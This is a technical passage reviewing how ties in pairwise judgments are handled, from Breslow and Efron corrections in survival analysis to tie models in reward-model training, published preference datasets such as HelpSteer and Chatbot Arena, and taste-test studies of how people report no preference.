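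At an effect of 0.6, however, Breslow's method was more accurate than Efron's, with a root-mean-square error of 0.162 compared with 0.168. Pulling estimates toward zero biases them but also reduces their random variation, and this reduction can outweigh the bias when effects are small and data are limited. Splitting ties also pulls reward differences toward zero, so it could have the same advantage when judgments are scarce.

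Huang and colleagues also tested a close approximation to the exact method, which averages over every possible order of the tied events. The approximation's bias never exceeded 0.006 with 500 people. Because this bias is small and they credit the exact method to Kalbfleisch and Prentice, the overestimates in the 1997 study probably come from something other than the averaging.

In real data on 3,605 older adults, 307 had become frail by the first follow-up visit and another 187 by the second. Breslow's estimates differed by up to 8% from those of a model designed for grouped times, and Efron's by less than 1%.

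Such errors matter in drug trials because Breslow's method is the default in SAS and Stata. Mehrotra and Zhang (2018), in *Hazard ratio estimation and inference in clinical trials*, warn that the method can be severely biased when many patients have the event within a short period. They also warn that two results that trials often report together can conflict. The logrank test, a standard comparison of two survival curves, can be significant while the 95% interval from the Cox model still includes no effect. They recommend using Efron's method for both the test and the interval, which prevents this conflict.

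Efron's method also fails when ties are heavy and subjects' risks differ enough. *An Accurate Computational Approach for Partial Likelihood Using Poisson-Binomial Distributions* (Cho, Hong and Du, 2025) uses Cox's original definition of the partial likelihood. For each date, it divides the probability that the observed subjects had the event by the probability that the same number of subjects, whoever they were, had it. That number follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads from coins with different biases. A fast algorithm computes this distribution without listing every possible group of subjects. Breslow's formula replaces it with a simpler distribution that is accurate only when each subject's chance of an event on a given date is small.

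The table shows the coverage of each method with 200 subjects. Cho and colleagues rounded the event times to either 1% or 20% of the study's length and varied the spread of the subjects' true scores.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Rounding | Breslow | Efron | Poisson-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 44.1% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| 2.25 | 20% | 0.8% | 23.2% | 88.5% |
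| 3 | 20% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 75.5% |

Coverage also gives a rough idea of the bias. In the second row, the true effect was 1 and Breslow's average standard error was 0.09. If that standard error was about right, coverage of 44% implies a bias of about 0.19. The new method had much less bias than the other two in the harder settings, but its coverage of 75.5% in the last row shows that it was not exact in practice. One reason may be that it needs an estimate of the baseline event rate, which Cho and colleagues took from Efron's method.

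Simulations of the same method can give different results. In *Efficient estimation of grouped survival models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 patients and a genetic variant with an effect of 1. Efron's method underestimated the effect when the variant's frequency was 5% or 20%, but not when it was 50%. Dropout may explain the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. If a patient had the event and left the study in the same interval, Li and colleagues recorded only the departure, which removes more events from patients at high risk.

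Li and colleagues also tested the "exact" option in R's survival package, which is Cox's discrete method, and again found underestimates for the rarer variants. This is surprising because the discrete method estimates odds ratios, which are larger than hazard ratios. Suppose 20% of one group and 45.5% of another have the event in an interval. The log hazard ratio is then 1.00, while the log odds ratio is 1.21. Using a method designed for a different kind of tie can therefore give results on the wrong scale, however many patients are in the study.

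### Ranked measurements

In *Handling ties in continuous outcomes for confounder adjustment with rank-ordered logit*, Ning, Tan and colleagues (2019) used the rank-ordered logit, another name for the Plackett-Luce model, to rank people by a continuous measurement that could contain ties. They compared Breslow's and Efron's methods from survival analysis with perturbation, which breaks ties by adding small random amounts to the tied values.

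All three methods worked well with few ties. More ties increased the bias and reduced the power to detect an effect, and both problems were somewhat worse when the model did not match the process that generated the data. Perturbation generally had the most power, followed by Efron's method and then Breslow's. It also kept its false positive rate near the intended 5%, whereas the rate for Efron's method fell below that.

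Ning and colleagues' result seems to favor coin flips, even though they discard information about Δ. It shows that random tie-breaking can detect an effect more often than a method that assumes too much variation, but not that randomness adds information. In the earlier sign-test example, coin flips also did better than counting each tie as half a win, but dropping the ties did better than either. Ning and colleagues did not include dropping ties in their comparison.

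### Simulated rewards

Liu, Ge and Zhu ran a similar test on reward models. They generated a random true reward function in which prompts were whole numbers and responses were strings of digits from 0 to 3. They drew wins, losses and ties from the Rao-Kupper model, then trained two copies of the same neural network. They trained one with the Rao-Kupper likelihood, keeping the ties, and the other with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, after deciding each tie by a coin flip.

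Liu, Ge and Zhu measured each network's average absolute error in Δ. The Bradley-Terry network's error was larger by 0.021 at θ = 2, by 0.024 at θ = 5 and by 0.035 at θ = 10. They do not report the typical size of the true differences or either network's own error. An improvement of 0.02 would be substantial if true differences were typically 0.1, but would hardly matter if they were typically 2.

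The paper's Theorem 4.3 provides a rough check on the reported gaps. For a true difference of 1, it predicts a Bradley-Terry bias of 0.10, 0.42 and 0.64 at the three settings, far more than the gaps reported. Small true rewards could explain this, but if the rewards were the same at each setting, they would not explain why the gap grew so slowly. For any true difference, the theorem predicts a bias at least six times as large at θ = 10 as at θ = 2, whereas the reported gap was only 1.7 times as large.

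Random error may be part of the explanation. Suppose the true difference is 0.5, θ is 5, and 100 people judge the pair. Bradley-Terry with coin flips has a bias of 0.22 and an average absolute error of about 0.25. The Rao-Kupper model has little bias, but its estimates still vary from sample to sample, so its average absolute error is about 0.16. The two errors therefore differ by only about 0.08. Incomplete training could also hide some of the bias.

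The simulation also favored the Rao-Kupper model by design, because the labels came from that model. The coin flips favored it further by imposing the theorem's assumption about forced choices. Liu, Ge and Zhu report no comparison with half labels or dropping ties, and no test with a wrong value of θ. Their result confirms that the bias appears in a trained network, but it cannot show which tie model suits human annotators.

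### Simulated ordinal feedback

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against the Rao-Kupper model, and their simulation favors splitting ties. They took the scores of a large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, as the truth and converted them into each response's probability of winning. They drew labels with two, three or five levels from these probabilities, then trained two small language models, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a two-billion-parameter Gemma, as reward models.

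Training on labels with a tie level instead of plain wins and losses raised accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, from 76.7% to 80.2% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. On data like the training set, the gains were at most 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs.

The labels in this simulation satisfied the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption by construction. If a response's true chance of winning was 80%, the simulated annotators chose it 60% of the time and reported a tie 40% of the time. They never chose the weaker response, and they always called equal responses a tie. Real annotators are unlikely to be so consistent.

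Neither reward simulation fitted a model to labels from a different tie model, but the result for a single pair is easy to calculate. The table gives it for unlimited judgments and a true difference of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. At ν = 1, equal responses tie half the time under Davidson's model, and the model's estimates are twice those from counting each tie as half a win.

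| Source of the labels | Half labels | Dropping ties | Rao-Kupper, θ = 5 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Pan and colleagues' three-level rule | 1.39 | no finite value | 2.06 | 2.77 |
| Rao-Kupper model, θ = 5 | 0.84 | 2.23 | 1.39 | 1.68 |

Each simulation generated labels in a way that suits the method it favors. Counting a tie as half a win for each response gives exactly the right estimate of the difference between them in the first row, but an estimate 40% too low in the second. Dropping ties fails completely in the first row because the remaining labels all favor the same response, so the estimated difference grows without limit.

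A second experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues shows a similar loss of control over the reward scale. They kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the percentage of ties. They measured the log loss against the true probabilities. This loss depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as their order. A model that gives every response the same reward has a loss of 0.69.

| Ties in training data | Llama: loss | Llama: accuracy | Gemma: loss | Gemma: accuracy |
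|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 92.2% | 6.48 | 93.6% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 93.4% | 0.60 | 94.7% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 93.4% | 0.58 | 95.3% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 92.7% | 0.61 | 95.2% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 34.3% | 0.69 | 48.1% |

Without ties, Gemma ranked 93.6% of pairs correctly, but its loss was more than nine times that of a model that treats all responses as equal. Its reward differences must have been far too large. For example, if one response should be preferred 80% of the time, the correct reward difference is 1.39, and a learned difference of 32 gives a loss of 6.4. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties reduced the loss to 0.60 and changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. The ties mainly corrected the scale of the rewards, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of their effect. When every pair was a tie, both models learned to give all responses nearly the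 same reward.

### From large risk sets to pairs

The survival simulations support using Efron's method or the exact method, but this advice does not apply to pairs of responses. In Huang and colleagues' trial, most of the people at risk on each date did not have the event, so even a large group of tied people could be compared with the others. When the two responses in a pair tie, there is no third response to compare them with. The pair then has no effect on the fit under the exact method, and Efron's method becomes equivalent to Breslow's.

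Rounding can produce ties in pairs just as it does in survival times. Suppose responses A and B have random waiting times, the shorter time wins, and A's rate is e times B's, so Δ = 1. An observer records only the interval in which each time falls. B has a 20% chance of finishing in any interval it reaches, and A has a 45.5% chance. A then wins 64.5% of comparisons, B wins 19.3%, and 16.1% are ties. An annotator who gave each response a coarse grade and compared the grades could produce ties similarly.

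The table compares the average estimates in Huang and colleagues' trial with the estimates each method would produce from unlimited pairs. The true difference is 1 in both columns, but the two settings have different rates of ties.

| Method | Trial with 500 people | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (for pairs, dropping ties) | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Efron | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Breslow | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Half labels | – | 0.97 |

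Dropping ties overestimates the difference because rounding turns 28% of B's wins into ties but only 12% of A's. Half labels restore most of those wins but become less accurate as the intervals get wider. If B has a 50% chance of finishing in each interval, half labels give an estimate of 0.79 and dropping ties gives 1.72.

The survival results are a better guide when annotators rank many responses to each prompt and tie only a few of them. Most pairs in the ranking are then untied, as in Ning and colleagues' simulations with few ties, where all three methods worked well.

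## Published pipelines and datasets: what happens to ties in practice

The first developers to train on human comparisons let annotators report ties and counted each tie as half a preference for each option. Most later developers have made annotators choose, and several then remove pairs whose responses seemed close in quality. Developers describe these rules in their reports but rarely test them separately, because they tend to change the data, the model and the loss at the same time.

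### Early systems that kept ties

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The training data included equal pairs with a label of one half and excluded pairs that the contractor could not compare.

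The model also included a 10% chance that the human answered at random. The predicted probability of a win is 0.9 · σ(Δ) + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. At Δ = 5, a half label pulls Δ toward zero with a gradient of only 0.05, compared with 0.49 in the plain Bradley-Terry model, because a random answer is the more likely explanation for a tie between such unequal clips. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed standard deviation before using them, which would remove any uniform shrinkage caused by half labels.

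In some experiments, a program replaced the contractors and preferred whichever clip had the higher true reward. Both clips in an Atari pair often had a reward of zero, so the program reported many ties. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties still gave the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common".

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of web searches. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which annotators rated one answer better, worse or equally good overall. Ties became 50% labels in training. Each tie also counted as half a win in evaluation, where people preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. If 20% of those comparisons were ties, the model won 46% outright and lost 34%, and dropping the ties would have raised its score to 57.5%.

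Labeling ties as 0.5 probably did little harm to WebGPT's best model. It generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards mattered, not their scale.

Developers can also drop ties when they reuse another group's data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models, lists 13,333 comparisons from WebGPT, although OpenAI released 19,578. The report doesn't explain the missing third, which could be ties or comparisons removed by another filter.

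### Forced choices and Llama 2's margin loss

Anthropic's early eight-point scale forced labelers to choose one response over the other. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, labelers instead ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, as Lambert recounts, and training used the pairs within each ranking. If a labeler sorted nine responses into three groups of three without ranking the responses inside each group, 9 of the 36 pairs would be ties, and dropping them would leave 27.

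For Llama 2, annotators named a winner and rated how much better it was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last rating combines near-ties with doubt, but it still records a winner. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and used the ratings in the loss:

−log σ(Δ − m).

The margin m is large when the annotator saw a clear difference and small when the responses seemed similar. With m subtracted, the label's predicted probability exceeds one half only if the winner's score leads by more than m.

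The table shows how strongly each label pushes Δ upward, using margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as an example.

| Rating | Margin m | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Better | 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Under the margin loss, a near-tie has the weakest effect, but it still widens the winner's lead. If the current reward difference is 3 and the annotator says the winner is negligibly better, the label is evidence that 3 is too large, yet the loss pushes the difference slightly higher.

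This is because σ(Δ − m) is the Rao-Kupper probability of a win with a threshold of m, so each rating sets a minimum for the perceived difference but no maximum. "Slightly better" counts as "better by at least 1", not as "better by between 1 and 2". The ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues sets both limits because it has a threshold at each boundary between ratings. If "negligibly better" had boundaries at 0 and 1 in that model, the label would pull a difference of 3 downward with a strength of 0.83.

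The margin also makes reward differences larger. If 69 of 100 people choose A, a margin of 1 on every label raises the fitted difference from 0.80 to 1.36, and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.21.

Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the responses were easy to tell apart. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. The last figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If annotators choose almost at random between similar responses, no reward model can predict their choices well.

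*Llama 2* also gives indirect evidence of how common near-ties were. On the safety test set, the safety reward model's accuracy was 64.5% overall, but 65.7% on "slightly better" pairs and higher still on clearer ones. If the overall figure counts every pair equally, at least about a tenth of the pairs must have had the weakest rating.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested the margin loss, with margins of 1, 2 and 3, on data they had collected at NVIDIA. Reward models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5% on RewardBench. A third model scored 92.7% with the loss −m log σ(Δ), which multiplies the plain loss by the preference strength m. A tie with a strength of zero would have no effect under this loss. The training data excluded ties, so the scores do not show how well any of these losses handles them.

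### Discarding close pairs

Meta removed the margin from its next reward model because the margin helped less as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators still chose among four ratings, the weakest now being "marginally better". Meta used only pairs with the two strongest ratings for both the reward model and DPO. The paper's description of the data does not give the number of pairs discarded.

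If annotators rate pairs by the difference they perceive, this rule is like dropping ties under the Rao-Kupper model with a higher threshold, so it inflates reward differences more than dropping only ties would. The Llama 3 report cannot show whether this harmed the model, because Meta also used new data, new models and a modified version of DPO.

HelpSteer2-Preference contains ties even though its annotators had no tie option. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look more closely at small differences. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result to the nearest whole number, which produced a tie when the result was zero. They discarded the 10% of tasks in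 which the three ratings spanned more than two points.

After this filter, 22% of the remaining pairs had an average of zero. Wang and colleagues excluded these too, reasoning that such preferences were uncertain and could add noise. This left 7,118 pairs for training and validation. Together, the two filters removed about 30% of the tasks.

With three ratings, each of these zeros comes from a two-to-one split between −1 and 1, where every annotator saw a slight difference but they disagreed on which response was better. Those ratings are two points apart, while any other two ratings with opposite signs are at least three points apart and fail the first filter. A majority vote would have recorded the same pair as a win for one response.

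In the pairs that remain, all three ratings favor the same response. This filtering can greatly enlarge the reward scale. Suppose three people judge each pair independently, and each prefers A with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the true reward difference. When all three agree, the odds that they chose A are the cube of one person's odds, so Bradley-Terry learns a difference of 3Δ. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the true difference is 0.85 and the learned one is 2.54. With four or five annotators, the filter is less strict because three similar ratings can pass even if the others disagree.

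Agreement between annotators also rises, partly because the filters remove disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured it with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after removing zeros.

The team used nearly the same procedure for a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They did not train reward models on pairs whose ratings averaged zero, but they released those pairs, so other researchers can test different treatments.

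Annotators could also answer "Neither response is valid". In HelpSteer2, this answer removed only that annotator's rating, but in HelpSteer3, a single such answer removed the whole pair. If each of three annotators independently gave this answer 5% of the time, the HelpSteer3 rule would remove 14% of the pairs.

Close ratings were much more common in HelpSteer3's multilingual subset, where the averages cluster near zero, than in its general, science and coding subsets, where they cluster near −2 and 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotation companies may have trained their annotators differently, since Translated handled the multilingual subset and Scale AI handled the other three. But Scale AI also collected HelpSteer2, where the averages cluster near zero as well. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the simpler prompts in ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations with ChatGPT,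 may have produced responses of more similar quality. This explanation fits both datasets better, because HelpSteer2 and the multilingual subset both took prompts from ShareGPT.

The HelpSteer datasets may not be typical of commercial practice. Lambert calls them the largest recent human preference datasets released for models, and says that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

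### Chatbot Arena's two buttons

Chatbot Arena compares models instead of training them, but it has collected many explicit ties. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), users who can't decide between the two answers can continue the conversation until one model seems better, or press "tie" or "both are bad" if they remain unsure. The site had received about 240,000 votes by January 2024.

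To rate the models, Chiang and colleagues give each vote a label H between 0 and 1 and fit Bradley-Terry with the usual loss for fractional labels. They mainly discuss wins and losses, but this loss also accepts H = 0.5, which the site's online ratings have used for ties. The label has no separate value for "both are bad". Such a vote can be counted as one half or left out, but either way the ratings lose the information that both answers failed. A tie between two excellent answers would have the same effect as a tie between two useless ones, because Bradley-Terry uses only differences in quality.

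Half labels also affect the uncertainty of the ratings. If two equally good models tie 35% of the time, the variance of H is 0.16, but Bradley-Terry implies 0.25, so the usual formula makes standard errors 24% too large. Chiang and colleagues avoid this problem with a "sandwich" estimate, which takes the variation from the votes themselves.

Roughly 30–40% of the comparisons in the Arena data that Tang and colleagues studied were ties. That share depends partly on which models the site compares. Chiang and colleagues showed users more pairs of similar models because these are the hardest to rank. A site that paired models at random would probably record fewer ties.

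The table compares the pipelines and datasets. A dash means that the table has no figure for the share of ties.

| System | Could annotators report a tie? | Share of ties or near-ties | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, with a separate answer for clips they could not compare | – | Half label for equal clips; the others left out |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Yes | – | Half label |
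| Anthropic's early data, 2022 | No, on the eight-point scale | – | Reduced to a win or loss |
| Llama 2, 2023 | No, but they could choose "negligibly better / unsure" | At least about 10% of safety test pairs (inferred) | Kept as a win, with the smallest margin |
| Llama 3, 2024 | No, but they could choose "marginally better" | – | Two weaker ratings discarded |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | No | 22% of averages were zero | Dropped |
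| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | No | – | Released, but left out of reward training |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes, "tie" or "both are bad" | Roughly 30–40% | Half label for ties in online ratings |

### What a 30% tie rate costs

If 30% of a developer's 100,000 judgments are ties, dropping them leaves 70,000. Getting 100,000 wins and losses would take about 143,000 judgments, so each usable label costs 43% more. At the same rate, a developer with a dataset the size of Meta's for Llama 2 would discard about 425,000 comparisons.

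The loss can be larger when several people judge each pair. Suppose three annotators judge each of 100,000 pairs, and each independently chooses A 45% of the time, B 25% and a tie 30%. The developer keeps a pair only if at least two annotators choose the same winner.

| Result of the three judgments | Pairs |
|---|---|
| At least two choose A | 42,525 |
| At least two choose B | 15,625 |
| At least two report a tie | 21,600 |
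| One chooses A, one chooses B and one reports a tie | 20,250 |

The rule discards the last two groups, which make up 42% of the pairs. Of the 125,550 judgments in those groups, 59,400 have a winner, so dropping pairs can discard nearly as many wins and losses as ties.

Another 23,850 ties are lost from the pairs that the developer keeps, because the other two annotators chose the same winner and the final dataset records an ordinary win. Majority voting also enlarges the reward scale. Individual judgments favor A over B by 45 to 25, which gives a reward difference of 0.59. After the majority vote, the difference is 1.00.

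In real data, the losses would be less even. Annotators report more ties when responses are close in quality, so dropping ties removes close pairs more often than pairs with a clear winner.

### Ties that leave no record

Many preference datasets begin with a separate score for each response, often from an AI model, and developers then use the scores to form pairs. Lambert explains that the method used for UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, pairs the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Two responses that tie for the highest score are never paired with each other, and the finished dataset doesn't record the tie.

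Equal scores do not reliably show that annotators consider two responses equally good. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness before comparing the two. The scores were equal in about 27% of the tasks, but in 45.5% of those cases the annotators still preferred one response on average. A developer who discarded every pair with equal scores would lose a stated preference in about 12% of all tasks.

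In another 7.4% of the tasks, the helpfulness scores differed but the comparison averaged to zero. In total, 27% of the tasks were ties by score and 22% by comparison, but only about 15% were ties by both. The tie rate therefore depends on how the developer defines a tie, even when the same people judge the same responses.

AI judges can report ties directly. A widely used prompt from MT-Bench asks a language model to answer A or B for the better response, or C for a tie. Lambert notes that many developers now use such judges to create preference data. These developers must decide how to handle the C answers before training with Bradley-Terry.

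Pairing only the best and worst responses to a prompt removes close comparisons without labeling them. According to a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, the developers of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba, sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best and worst for DPO. If the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, about 11% of random pairs differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, but the best and worst of eight responses almost never do. The best and worst are 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for a random pair.

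The procedure also leaves most pairs unused. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence, which gives 496 possible pairs, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as the clear preference pair.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses can turn a tie into an apparently clear win. If eight responses are equally good but the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 1.4 on average, and the dataset will record a winner and a loser. Sampling more responses widens this gap, because the largest errors become more extreme.

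A dataset built from existing ones also lacks any ties that were removed from them. Skywork-Preference, for example, combines selected data from HelpSteer2 and several other sources, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of earlier datasets.

Published datasets probably still contain some close pairs recorded as ordinary wins. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a separate reward model to check five open DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and TuluDPO (the preference data for the open model Tülu 3). In four of the five, the reward model gave the response marked as better a higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of code, where errors may make the worse response easier to identify.

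Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some labels may be arbitrary because the responses are nearly identical. If this were the only reason the labels and the reward model disagreed, and the labels on such pairs were random, ties would make up 40–60% of the four datasets, since a random label agrees with the reward model half the time. The true share could be much lower, because mistakes by the original judges or the reward model would also cause disagreement. Some of the datasets record only a winner and a loser, so readers cannot tell close pairs from clear ones by their labels.

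## Studies of annotators and voters: what people mean by a tie

Datasets show how often people report ties, but not why. Researchers have looked for reasons in Chatbot Arena votes, taste tests and laboratory tasks with a correct answer. The reasons matter because training should bring two responses' rewards closer together when a tie reflects their similarity, but not when it only reflects the annotator's habits.

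### Draws between chatbots

Tang and colleagues asked whether a draw on Chatbot Arena means that the two models are equally good. They used about 106,000 comparisons among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 among 17 models that interpret images. They went through each set in chronological order, predicting each vote from the two models' current ratings and then updating those ratings. They predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected chances of winning were close enough.

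They tested four rating systems, first updating ratings on every vote and then skipping the updates for draws. The accuracy scores still included draws. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

| Rating system | Change in accuracy, skipping draws | Change in accuracy, skipping votes at random |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry, updated after each vote | +1.1% | −0.1% |
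| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

These are relative changes, averaged over the datasets. For Bradley-Terry on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping draws improved predictions of draws and slightly improved predictions of who won the decisive votes. The latter predictions depend only on the order of the ratings. TrueSkill, the only one of the four with a likelihood for draws, gained least. Its likelihood comes from a threshold model like Rao and Kupper's, but with normally distributed errors.

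The gains from skipping draws don't prove that draws carry no information. Elo moves the ratings by a fixed step after every vote, so they keep fluctuating no matter how many votes arrive. Draws pull ratings together, which shrinks the gap between two models by more than it reduces the fluctuations. If 35% of the votes between two slightly unequal models are draws and Davidson's model is exactly right, skipping draws makes the squared gap about 54% larger relative to the random variance, once the ratings fluctuate around stable averages. Reducing the step size by 35% would improve that ratio just as much, while skipping votes at random would leave it unchanged. Arena's Bradley-Terry rule enters a draw as a win plus a loss, which pulls twice as hard as a half label and makes the problem worse. Tang and colleagues report no comparison with smaller steps, so part of the gain could come from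 the step size.

They also examined which queries led to draws. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely at the lowest difficulty rating and 1.35 times as likely at the lowest subjectivity rating. If other queries ended in draws 34% of the time, the easiest ones would about 47% of the time. The remaining ratings made no significant difference, except that the most subjective queries ended in draws less often.

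The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often a comparison ended in a draw. Across all 106,000 text comparisons, only the tenth with the largest gaps had noticeably fewer draws, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend more on the query than on whether the models are equal.

But the tie models predict almost the same flat pattern, because most models on the site are close in strength. The higher-rated model won about 61% of the decisive text votes, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.46. If equal models drew 35% of the time, Davidson's model would predict 34% at that gap and 32% at a gap of 1. The Rao-Kupper model predicts a steeper fall, to 28% at a gap of 1. A developer should therefore expect a weak relation between draws and ratings even if draws reflect closeness.

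### Equal answers from unequal models

A leaderboard rates models across many queries, while a reward model scores responses to one prompt. When two models both answer an easy question correctly, their answers are equally good, even if one model is much stronger.

Suppose that half of the questions are easy and always end in a tie, and that the stronger model wins 80% of the hard ones. Counting ties as half a win gives the stronger model a score of 65% and a rating lead of 0.62. Dropping ties gives it 80% and a lead of 1.39, which better reflects its advantage on hard questions. A reward model needs neither average, but it should learn a difference of zero between two correct answers to an easy question, and the tie provides evidence for that. If the developer drops that pair, the training data loses an example that would discourage the reward model from favoring, say, the longer answer.

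Votes on Search Arena, the site's section for models that search the web, show that ties reflect similar answers. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,103 comparisons in which each model gave one answer to a single question. For each comparison, GPT-4.1 listed about a dozen facts that a good answer should contain, then checked which of them each answer supported. Winning answers tended to cover more of the facts than losing ones, and when users had voted for a tie, the differences in coverage clustered around zero.

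Human ties correspond only loosely to equal coverage scores. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.07 for calling two scores equal because it came closest to dividing the human ties evenly among predicted wins for one answer, predicted wins for the other and predicted ties. Roughly two thirds of the human ties therefore had a larger gap in coverage. Users care about more than facts, and the same scores matched the user's choice in just 54% of the decisive votes.

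Users called 20.5% of these comparisons ties and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%, so more than a third of the votes without a winner were for two bad answers. This mix might explain why difficulty mattered only at the bottom of Tang and colleagues' scale. Easier questions should produce more pairs of good answers and harder ones more pairs of bad answers, so the total could stay flat across the rest of the scale.

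### Preferences between identical products

People who run taste tests can present the same item twice and see how often tasters report a tie when the true difference is zero, a method that is rare in AI research.

People report ties surprisingly rarely. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of products that were as close to identical as the researchers could make them. When people compared potato chips and had a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it, and the rest said they preferred one of the samples. Moving the option to a different place on the form made no significant difference, but offering two or three kinds of "no preference" raised the total share choosing any of them to as much as 60%. Korean participants chose the single option less often than Americans did.

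These percentages determine the tie parameters. If equal items tie 30% of the time, the Rao-Kupper threshold θ is 1.86 and Davidson's ν is 0.43. At 60%, θ is 4 and ν is 1.5. The form changed the tie rate even though people's sense of taste stayed the same, so a developer who adds a "both are fine" button next to "can't tell" should estimate the tie parameter again. The 50% tie rate that Chen and colleagues assumed for equal responses lies between these two results.

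Instructions can strongly affect whether people report a tie. Asking people which sample they prefer suggests that the samples differ. Researchers sometimes use identical samples to screen out people who respond to this suggestion, and typically only 20–35% of participants remain. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* describes unusual instructions and questions that reverse the suggestion. With these, 80–90% of participants remained.

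People who can taste the difference between two samples may still have no preference. Lam, King and colleagues (2018) had 90 consumers compare two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks, using three test methods. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any test, and some of those who did had shown that they could tell the samples apart. An annotator can likewise see that one answer is more formal than another and not care. The two responses are then equal in value to that annotator, and a reward difference of zero is correct. In the same study, even consumers who gave consistent answers within one method often contradicted them under another.

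### What people choose when they can't report a tie

If people who see no winner had to name one, they might split evenly, or in the same proportions as people who do have a preference. Liu, Ge and Zhu's theorem about forced choices assumes an even split, as does *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on product testing, for people who can't tell two products apart. The proportional split follows from Luce's axiom.

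Market researchers have turned three answers into two by splitting the "no preference" votes evenly or in proportion to the other votes. Baumgardner and Tatham, two consultants, advise against both. Suppose that 48 of 100 people prefer A, 32 prefer B and 20 have no preference. A test that keeps all three outcomes gives a p-value of 7%, and dropping the neutral votes gives nearly the same result. An even split raises the p-value to 11%. A proportional split turns the result into 60 against 40 and lowers the p-value to 4.6%, which makes the difference look significant without any new evidence. Baumgardner and Tatham also say they are uncomfortable attributing to consumers an answer that researchers have made up.

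The practice of redistributing neutral answers to the two products still continued. Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, finds it in both the 1998 and 2016 editions of an industry guide for testing claims such as "tastes better". In the 1998 edition, the interviewer asked people to choose but accepted "no preference" from those who volunteered it. The 2016 edition recommends printing the option on the form.

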